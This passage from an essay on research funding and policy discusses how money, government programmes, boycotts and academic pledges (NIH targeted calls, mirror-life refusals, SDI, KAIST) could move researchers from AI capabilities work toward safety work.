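These tools work only if money can change what researchers study. The most careful estimate of how much money this takes comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. These calls let economists measure how far scientists will move from their usual work to compete for a known sum.

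Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare topics the two have in common. The data covered 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in every 1,800. Myers modelled the decision roughly as follows:

Entryᵢⱼ = *F*(*s*ᵢⱼ) + *G*(*p*ⱼ) + *δn*ᵢⱼ + *γX*ⱼ + error

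Here entry is 1 if scientist *i* applied to call *j* and 0 if not. The similarity between the scientist's past work and the call is *s*, the money available is *p*, the number of competitors the scientist expects is *n*, and *X* stands for other features of the call. *F* and *G* describe how similarity and money affect the decision to apply. Myers could compare the two effects to calculate how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

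The equation has to include expected competition because an attractive call draws many applicants. Without it, Myers might have attributed some of the appeal of a call's subject to its money. Scientists' expectations aren't in the data, so Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying and used the sum of everyone else's chances as the competition that scientist expected.

Money mattered much less than similarity. Expected funding had to increase fourfold to move a scientist's next project by one standard deviation, which is a small change in practice. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before making a 30 per cent change. No common NIH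 grant was that large. The same money would pay the stipends and research funds of nineteen Future of Life Institute fellows for five years.

A standard deviation is a small change. Myers illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and whose possible next projects include testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and developing a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. For a student, moving from work on language models to work on their safety could be a similarly small change if the tools stay the same, or a much larger one if the new work is theoretical.

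Myers compared applicants for targeted NIH grants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winning a grant led scientists to publish more and to write papers closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a funder who wants a lasting change may have to keep paying scientists or give them another reason to stay with the subject.

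These figures are for medical scientists, who may be harder to redirect than AI researchers. Single pieces of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, and a virologist who changes topic may have to replace several. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fund subjects scientists had neglected, so some of the money may have compensated people for working on an unattractive subject. Established scientists also have more to lose by moving than students do, and the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) highlights the high cost of changing researchers' direction once their careers have begun.

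The best argument for funding doctorates is that, if specialising makes people expensive to move, influencing a student's first specialism should be cheaper than paying a professor to leave an established one. A student who has spent five years on safety would also be expensive for others to move out of the field. This is an inference from Myers's results, because Myers didn't study first-year students. Myers also noted that almost no major funder paid scientists just to change field. A philanthropist could try this with a grant that covers a year of retraining and doesn't require papers.

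Myers's $1 million a year isn't directly comparable to a frontier company's salary, because a grant mostly pays for staff and equipment, while a salary is the researcher's own money. The company also improves the researcher's working conditions by supplying compute, so a foundation that matched only the salary would still be offering less.

### The refusal to fund mirror life

Biologists recently persuaded several funders not to support the creation of mirror organisms, before anyone had made one. The amino acids in living things are nearly all of one "handedness", as are the building blocks of DNA. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite versions of these molecules. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and settled on making mirror bacteria. "Everybody thought this was cool," one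 of them, John Glass, recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was looking into biological catastrophes, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study risks that included mirror life. Esvelt came to fear that mirror bacteria could escape a laboratory and infect people, animals and plants, whose immune systems would hardly detect them. In 2022 he put the argument to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear what was wrong with it. Relman couldn't refute it, and neither could the leading specialists he asked in other fields. A larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then spent months trying to prove that mirror life would be safe. Ornes reports that Glass began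 to feel ill on realising where twenty years of work might lead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they weren't extraordinarily dangerous. It called for a ban on research with that goal, and asked that funders "make clear that they will not support such work". It also opposed making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But it asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which might become useful drugs, and said most research on synthetic cells should continue, so students doing related work could carry on much as before.

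Some American funders did what the scientists asked. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. It had already given $30,000 in 2024 for scientists to discuss the danger, according to its grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024). Renaissance Philanthropy published "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms" in November 2025.

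Public bodies have mostly been more cautious. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that Britain's main research funder had done no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place. The NSF, which backed work on mirror cells in 2019, has more recently funded research on mirror DNA, partly to understand the threat.

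It is hard to say how much the refusals achieved. The scientists behind the warning told Ireland that they didn't believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Some of the people most able to do it had already changed their minds, so the funders were mostly ruling out grants that nobody wanted. The refusals might still deter newcomers. Philanthropists probably had more influence earlier, when they paid someone to investigate the risk and brought together specialists who didn't know one another's work.

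Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks such ribosomes could help produce medicines and that living mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that nearly everyone agrees mirror organisms are a bad idea, but preventing them is proving harder than one might expect. There is time to settle this, because mirror life doesn't exist yet and may be ten to thirty years away, according to Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

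### Why refusing to fund AI would do less

Funders have less influence over AI capabilities research than over work on mirror bacteria, mainly because AI attracts private money. Nobody sells mirror bacteria, so anyone who wants to make one depends heavily on public and charitable grants, and a few dozen funders could make the work very difficult by withholding them. Frontier AI companies pay for capabilities research with their own revenue and their investors' money. If every foundation refused to support this research, university groups would lose some projects, but the companies would hardly be affected.

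Donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good, give away far less than investors put into AI. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, says that six such grantmakers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. These donors support many causes besides AI, but even if all six had spent everything on AI, the total would have been less than one per cent of the $200–500 billion that the critic of RLHF took as total AI investment in 2023.

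The scientific case against advancing AI capabilities is also harder to make than the case against building mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could argue that mirror bacteria offered few benefits and that drug makers could get mirror molecules in other ways. AI already has many uses, and a student who gives up capabilities work may give up something that would help people. Funders can recognise a proposal to build a mirror cell far more easily than they can recognise capabilities work. The biologists also spoke up before anyone had built a mirror cell or owned a company that depended on one.

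A foundation could still copy the way the biologists reached their conclusion. It could pay capabilities and safety researchers to spend a year trying to refute a precise claim about a particular kind of AI research, and publish whatever they found. If the capabilities researchers came to accept the claim, their colleagues would have more reason to listen to them than to a campaigner. If they didn't, the foundation would know that before spending millions on redirection.

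### Ties between safety funders and AI companies

Some critics doubt that the main funders of AI safety would want to restrain AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority, and some went to work at AI companies to pursue it. Several of those companies became very valuable, and employees who own shares now have fortunes to give away. Some of this money goes to organisations that study, assess or criticise the companies it came from.

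Open Philanthropy also has older ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. People also move between funders and AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on fundamental questions about AI, left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

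All of this could happen without anyone being dishonest. A grantmaker may find it unpleasant to fund a campaign that would make friends' shares worthless, or may adopt their view that a careful company should keep competing. A doctoral student might avoid criticising Anthropic because a future funder or employer could object. Self-censorship of this kind wouldn't show up in any list of grants, which makes the charge difficult to test.

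The funders can reasonably reply that much of the knowledge about training frontier models is inside the companies that do it, so a foundation that avoided everyone connected with them would struggle to tell useful safety research from safetywashing. Many of the ties also exist because people took the danger seriously before it was common to do so, and went where they thought they could reduce it. Carlsmith wrote publicly about the move and disclosed that communications staff at both organisations had seen his post before he published it, which helps readers judge how independent the post is.

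Open Philanthropy's work on mirror life is some evidence that it can support restraint. It paid for an enquiry that led prominent scientists to oppose research they had once wanted to do. But its donors and their friends had no large investments in mirror bacteria, so the case doesn't show how Open Philanthropy would act against a company in which they did.

The Future of Life Institute has chosen to keep its distance from AI companies, and says its fellowships are meant to build a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". This gives its fellows a clear reason to avoid the companies for two years, but also cuts them off from some of the best-equipped safety teams. Coefficient Giving could keep its contacts and still answer part of the criticism. It could publish its donors' holdings in AI companies and let people without such holdings decide on grants that might hurt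 those companies, though friendships would be harder to regulate.

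## What can government programmes do?

Governments can pay researchers to change direction, as philanthropists can, but governments can also refuse them visas or send them to prison. Governments fund much of the training of AI researchers. Some own supercomputers and decide who may use them, and legislatures can outlaw a kind of research.

These tools work at different speeds. A new visa rule can change the next autumn's intake of doctoral students. A child who was ten when AI lessons began in 2025 would probably not finish a doctorate before about 2042, so a government that wanted to slow AI this decade would gain almost nothing by ending those lessons in primary schools.

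### Public money now trains more AI researchers

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order on AI education. It aimed to interest young people in AI early and so keep "America's global dominance" in the technology, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025) explains that officials had 90 to 120 days to launch a national AI competition for pupils and teachers, and were to develop online lessons with private partners, drawing on existing federal money. Trump also told the education secretary to favour AI in grants for teacher training, and the labor secretary to get more people into AI apprenticeships, according to Mondaq's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. Most of this teaches people to use AI, which isn't capabilities work and seldom leads to it.

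The National Science Foundation (NSF) influences people much closer to research. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for five AI research institutes, which are partnerships led by universities, and a hub to connect them. Its general Graduate Research Fellowship pays a student $37,000 a year for three years and gives the university $16,000 a year. The NSF could steer some fellows into safety research by reserving places for it, without funding fewer students. Some legislators want more AI fellowships of every kind. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published a bill in April with sections on NSF scholarships and fellowships in AI and on AI centres at community colleges. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but it wanted to shield AI research from the cut, and Congress kept most of the money.

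Britain's national research funder committed £117 million in 2023 to twelve centres for doctoral training in AI. Each centre recruits a group of students every year, teaches them together and pays their stipends. The funder's choice of centres shapes what hundreds of students study for most of a decade. One of the twelve, at the University of York, specialises in the safety of AI systems. If the next competition favoured centres like it, Britain could shift a large part of its AI doctorates towards safety without reducing the number of places.

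China's education ministry has more direct control, because universities need its approval to open a new degree subject. In 2019 it allowed 35 universities to offer a bachelor's degree in AI, and five years later about 500 did. The ministry could use the same procedure to reduce the number of AI degrees. But since 2017 the government's declared goal has been to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and closing AI degrees would work against that goal.

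Governments also buy compute. Canada has budgeted C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, according to *Canadian Governments Invest in Innovation Talent and Domestic Competitiveness*, a bulletin from the law firm Blakes. The bulletin describes a shift from leading in research towards building up Canadian companies. One of these companies is Cohere, which trains language models. The Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) records an earlier payment to help it obtain compute in a new Canadian data centre. A university group may use its time on a public machine for safety work, but money for a company that sells models mostly supports capabilities work.

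The American government has recently made it harder for foreign AI researchers to get work visas. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for the H-1B, the visa that foreign graduates often need to take a job at an American company. Trump said the fee was meant to protect American workers, and it was not intended to slow AI. Days later China opened a new visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer.

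### Public money for safety research

Governments have begun to pay for safety research too, nearly always on top of their other AI spending. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which took proposals in 2023 and early 2024, was a $20 million partnership with Open Philanthropy. It excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a by-product of making it better at standard tasks, a rule close to the expected-effect test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

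The NSF awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects in the first round. The whole programme cost about as much as the NSF typically spends on one AI institute over five years, so it could influence a few dozen doctoral students at most. But it shows that a public agency can write the distinction between safety and capabilities into a call for proposals, and that university researchers will apply on those terms.

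In 2025, Canada joined a British scheme for alignment research that offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million and access to compute for experiments "beyond typical academic reach" (Government of Canada, 2025). The compute may matter more than the grant to someone like the hypothetical student who wants to detect deception. The scheme also invites private investors to finance commercial alignment products, which could overlap with capabilities work, as RLHF did.

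The largest recent commitment is to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is one of the best-known advocates of caution about AI. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that in September the two governments together promised it C$300 million (US$216 million), although LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" that amount.

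Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will spend the money on more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. Bengio's team intends to build it without memory or goals of its own, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

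LawZero is a new option for doctoral students who want to work with advanced models but not at a frontier company. Few universities could offer the same compute. If a doctorate costs C$60,000 a year in stipend and fees, C$300 million would instead pay for a thousand students for five years. Those students would have far less to experiment with, but some would go on to train others.

LawZero's work might still advance capabilities, because it wants to build a new kind of advanced AI. If Scientist AI turns out to be good at reasoning about the world, a company could try to turn the same methods into a more capable agent. LawZero also chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, but it now expects most of its money to come from the governments of Canada and Germany. The Logic reports that its earlier donors gave about US$30 million, a seventh of what the two governments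 have promised.

Those governments aren't asking anyone to do less capabilities work. When Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited Berlin in November, he and his German counterpart discussed both the investment in LawZero and support for Cohere, which had merged with the German company Aleph Alpha. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) presents both as part of one plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A government that pays for both will train more safety researchers, but it may not slow AI at all.

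*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Brad Sherman's office, criticises society for spending trillions on making AI more powerful while doing "virtually no research" on preventing it from forming ambitions of its own. "Virtually no research" is an exaggeration, as LawZero and the NSF's programme show, but even C$300 million is tiny compared with trillions.

### What a ban on superintelligence would mean for universities

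Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. On 3 September 2026 they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill three weeks later, and it has not become law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

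In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that the ban would apply to any "person or entity", and they list no exemption for universities. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and an organisation could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. They list no measures on degrees, stipends or visas, so a department could keep training as many machine-learning researchers as before.

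How much research the department would have to give up depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. They also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's account of the first definition mentions only systems that exceed human ability. This difference matters to universities because today's best models already match people at many kinds of work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

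Of the three invented doctoral projects, the tumour classifier should be safe under any reading, because it does one narrow thing. The efficient-training project would probably be safe too, because it uses small models. The project on detecting deception would be most at risk, because it needs the strongest downloadable models and the student may have to modify them. A university lawyer who read about the 20-year sentence might well stop this safety project first. Congress could avoid this by licensing safety research or setting a threshold based on compute.

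The bill would probably affect the training pipeline mainly through demand for researchers. If frontier companies couldn't train stronger models, they would need fewer people to improve them. Fewer students would then probably choose the subject, as happened when job prospects worsened in 2025. But the new regulator would need people who can test models for dangerous abilities and remove those abilities, which would give safety graduates another employer.

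The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the ban would give up real benefits, since more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Supporters of the ban can accept this and still think the danger is greater. Someone who rejects the danger will see any restriction on AI researchers as a loss, whichever institution imposes it.

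### What happened when governments restricted other sciences

American stem-cell research shows what can happen when a government withdraws money from a field but leaves the research legal. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants only for research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with non-federal money.

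In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated how much stem-cell research Americans would have done without Bush's funding limit by comparing the field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference had emerged at about the same time and also excited biologists, but the limit didn't apply to it. The researchers counted the later papers that cited each field's founding papers, separating American work from work done elsewhere. If Americans fell behind other countries in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding limit was the most likely reason.

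American stem-cell research fell to 35–40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Researchers at elite universities drove much of the recovery, as did Americans who worked with foreign partners. Money was also arriving from other sources by then. In 2004 a Harvard team announced 17 new cell lines created with private funds, and Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research.

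A similar limit on federal money for AI capabilities would probably delay university research by less, since far more private money is available. It might also concentrate the work in a few rich universities with good connections to companies. However, Bush still let scientists use federal grants to study some cell lines, and a complete withdrawal of funds could have had a larger effect. Many stem-cell scientists also disagreed with the limit and had reason to look for ways around it, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror life were already largely persuaded before they asked for restrictions.

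The US government tried a temporary version with dangerous viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, sometimes to find out which mutations would make it more dangerous. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such experiments to stop voluntarily, whoever funded the work.

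Scientists could continue to study and test natural strains unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. An agency could also exempt a project if it was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later let ten resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. That month the NIH lifted the pause, and a new case-by-case review replaced it.

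The wording of the pause resembles the expected-effect test for capabilities work, and it was hard to apply for a similar reason: officials had to predict what an experiment would produce. Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina had already begun combining parts of a bat coronavirus with a SARS virus when the pause started, and the NIH let the study continue during its review. Officials reversed nearly half of their first decisions, even though they had only a few specialised laboratories and three named diseases to consider. For AI, officials would have to make such predictions for thousands of projects.

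### Where researchers go when public money stops

University researchers who lose federal money often replace some of it with money from companies. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, linked the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their later patents, publications and careers. They compared what researchers produced before and after a large, temporary cut happened to hit their narrow field with the record of researchers whose fields were not cut.

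The cuts led researchers to publish less, especially basic or high-quality work. Private funding rose but made up for only part of the loss. Researchers and their universities filed more patents, but these tended to be less important than earlier ones and more often belonged to the private funder. Fewer of the people affected started high-technology companies.

These results are mixed for a campaigner. Cutting public money for AI capabilities would leave some research undone, and the missing publications and start-ups might slow the field a little. But some professors would instead accept money from AI companies, which are interested in products, and their students would learn what those companies consider a good problem. A department that loses public grants also has less freedom to pay for safety work that no company wants. A government could reduce this effect by moving the money to safety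 grants instead of withdrawing it.

These cuts were accidents of budgeting, and nobody presented them as a judgement on the research. If a government stopped funding a topic because leading scientists considered it dangerous, some professors might hesitate to take company money for the same work, but Babina and colleagues couldn't test that.

A more familiar objection to restraint is that students and researchers will move to another country. AI researchers do often move abroad. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of people who had papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The figures below cover its "top-tier" group, roughly the best fifth of the field.

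| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The United States still employed more of these researchers than any other country in 2022, and relied heavily on people who had first studied elsewhere. But China had become a much more attractive place to stay. The American share fell by 17 percentage points without any American policy of restraint on AI, so campaigners can't assume that a student rejected by an American university would give up the subject. NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the number of these researchers working in the United States may have grown even as their share fell.

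People who have settled in a country are less likely to leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still doing research in the United States, despite political tension between the two countries. A modest cut in grants would probably lead few established researchers to leave the country, particularly if an American company would hire them.

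Restricting visas would probably push work abroad. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that when the United States limited H-1B visas, multinational companies employed more people at their foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China. A frontier company could do the same, and its researchers would then continue their capabilities work from Toronto or London, possibly with less American oversight.

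Chinese companies can also find many of the people they need at home. DeepSeek surprised American companies in early 2025 with a strong model that had cost comparatively little to train. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Closing American doctoral programmes to Chinese students would not have kept those researchers out of AI.

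Some American politicians care more about where capabilities work happens than whether it happens. The U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) is a Senate bill that would bar Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China, but a professor could keep doing the same research at home. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, which would do more to stop work from moving abroad. Export controls could also cause problems for universities, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign student on campus as an export. Most new computer science doctoral students in North America come from other countries, so Congress would need to specify which teaching and published research remained exempt.

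The objection is strongest for a small country acting alone. If Canada closed half its machine-learning doctoral programmes, many applicants would try the United States, where companies would be glad to hire them. Canada would then have less influence over how they worked. Paying for safety research is less likely to drive researchers abroad, since it gives them a reason to come. LawZero, which has offices in Montreal and Berlin, can recruit researchers who might otherwise have moved to California.

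## What can academics and departments do?

Professors control far less money than governments or large foundations, but they spend years with the students who become researchers. Most of their decisions about those students are small and go unnoticed outside the department.

### What academics decide

A supervisor's choice of projects probably matters most. A supervisor who doesn't want to advance capabilities can turn down a student who hopes to make training cheaper, or offer that student a topic in safety or medical imaging instead. The department doesn't have to vote on this, and the supervisor needs no new money if existing grants allow it. A professor who graduates one doctoral student a year for thirty years influences what thirty people first specialise in, and some of them will supervise students of their own.

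Admissions committees receive about eight applications for every offer, so they could favour applicants who want to work on safety without admitting fewer students. But applicants would soon learn to claim an interest in safety, just as some researchers learn to present capabilities work as safety work.

Professors could take the harsher step of refusing to recommend anyone for a job at a frontier company. A student who has spent five years with one supervisor can't get an equally informed reference from anyone else, so it would be fairer to announce such a policy before students join the group. Professors can also give advice, as Yoshua Bengio recently did in a letter to former students.

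Departments could also require every machine-learning student to learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Removing capabilities from the syllabus would be harder to justify, because people who want to make models safe need to know how to build them.

Companies offer universities research grants, free computing time and part-time jobs for professors. A professor can refuse all of these but has little say over the university's own investments. *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (2025), by staff and students at the University of Michigan, mentions research grants from OpenAI and Google. It also reports that the university committed a much larger sum, $198.7 million in one year, to three venture capital funds overseen by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

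Machine-learning researchers build their careers on conference papers, so the people who run conferences influence what researchers work on. They could give more prizes for safety research, or reject papers that mainly advance capabilities. So far they have preferred milder measures. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required authors to write a statement about how their work might affect society, and a year later they replaced it with a checklist. Authors could still publish capabilities work as long as they discussed its effects.

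### Personal refusals and departmental rules

A professor can refuse to supervise capabilities work without anyone's permission and can judge each project separately. But the professor also bears most of the losses, such as a grant or a good student, and a colleague in the same department can take both.

A departmental rule would close that gap. It would also help junior professors, who may be afraid to turn down a grant that the head of department wants. But it would bind colleagues who think the research is valuable, and someone would have to enforce it. A professor acting alone can manage with a rough judgement, but a department would need a written test for capabilities work, and no available test is reliable enough to apply without specialists.

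Many academics could also make the same personal promise in public. Each person still decides freely, but funders and students can see from the number of signatures what the profession thinks. Physicists did this on a large scale in the 1980s.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, a plan to protect the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. By 1985 the government was proposing to spend $26 billion on research over five years, according to Physics Today. That spring the Pentagon began recruiting university scientists and received about 3,000 inquiries, which officials advertised as a sign of great enthusiasm. Physicists who thought the programme was dangerous didn't want the government to count them among its supporters.

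In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking SDI money. By mid-June they were circulating a petition among professors, Physics Today reported. John Kogut and Michael Weissman led the effort at the University of Illinois. Signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. The pledge, as reproduced by the American Physical Society, argued that researchers at prestigious institutions who took part would lend the programme legitimacy just when its backers wanted more support in Congress. The organisers could therefore hope to succeed even if the Pentagon found all the scientists it needed.

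By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed the pledge, and a month later it had reached more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At 12 of them, a majority of the physics faculty had signed. In May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments. A similar pledge in Britain was signed by 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

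Some of the Cornell activists had first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, told Physics Today he thought they had dropped the idea because making research depend on political and moral considerations would create an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Cornell settled for conditions that applied to research on any topic. Applicants for SDI money had to state that the university didn't allow classified research and that sponsors couldn't use Cornell's name in publicity.

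The pledge was less popular with people whose work the Pentagon most wanted. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories wrote to Congress instead of taking the pledge. They had little control over where their funding came from, so for some, refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. Researchers at frontier AI companies are in much the same position today.

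Signing could also cost university physicists funding. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he wasn't keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Some signers expected to lose money anyway, because military grants were growing while other funding was getting tighter. "It probably will hurt them," one professor said of those who refused, in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985).

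People who sign petitions aren't a random sample, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 per cent. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. Many physicists evidently saw no contradiction between studying missile defence and opposing its use. An AI researcher could likewise support a ban on superintelligence and see nothing wrong with a doctoral project that makes training cheaper.

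### What happened to Star Wars

In the first months of 1986, the Pentagon office that dealt with universities received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for about a tenth of them, its spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). If the pledge had halved the number of proposals, there would still have been five for every grant. The office's chief scientist said that the pledge would have no impact and that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious motive to play down the pledge, and losing many of the best physicists may have lowered the quality of the proposals. But Gronlund also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

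Congress was a better target. In September 1989 the Senate voted 66 to 34 for a budget that the Los Angeles Times (1989) expected to bring the first cut in SDI's funding since Reagan took up the idea. But for 1992 Congress approved $4.15 billion, almost $1 billion more than the year before and the most SDI had ever received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991).

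In May 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced "the end of the 'Star Wars' era". He renamed the programme and prioritised ground-based defences against short-range missiles (Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus*). The missile defence budget for 1994 to 1999 was still $18 billion, and two-thirds of it went to these shorter-range systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Missile defense following the Bottom-Up Review*.

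The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but the pledge had little to do with that. Funding peaked six years after most of the signatures, and the programme changed course after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Physicists may have had more influence through their technical judgement. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could provide such a shield. Members of Congress could use that finding whether or not they cared that scientists had refused grants.

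### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers have organised a much smaller boycott, which worked within days. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a research centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Its planned projects included software for military command and for steering large unmanned submarines. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, feared the centre would help develop weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

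In early April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries published an open letter saying they would boycott every part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join any project that involved it. They published the letter just before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, when journalists were already interested in the subject.

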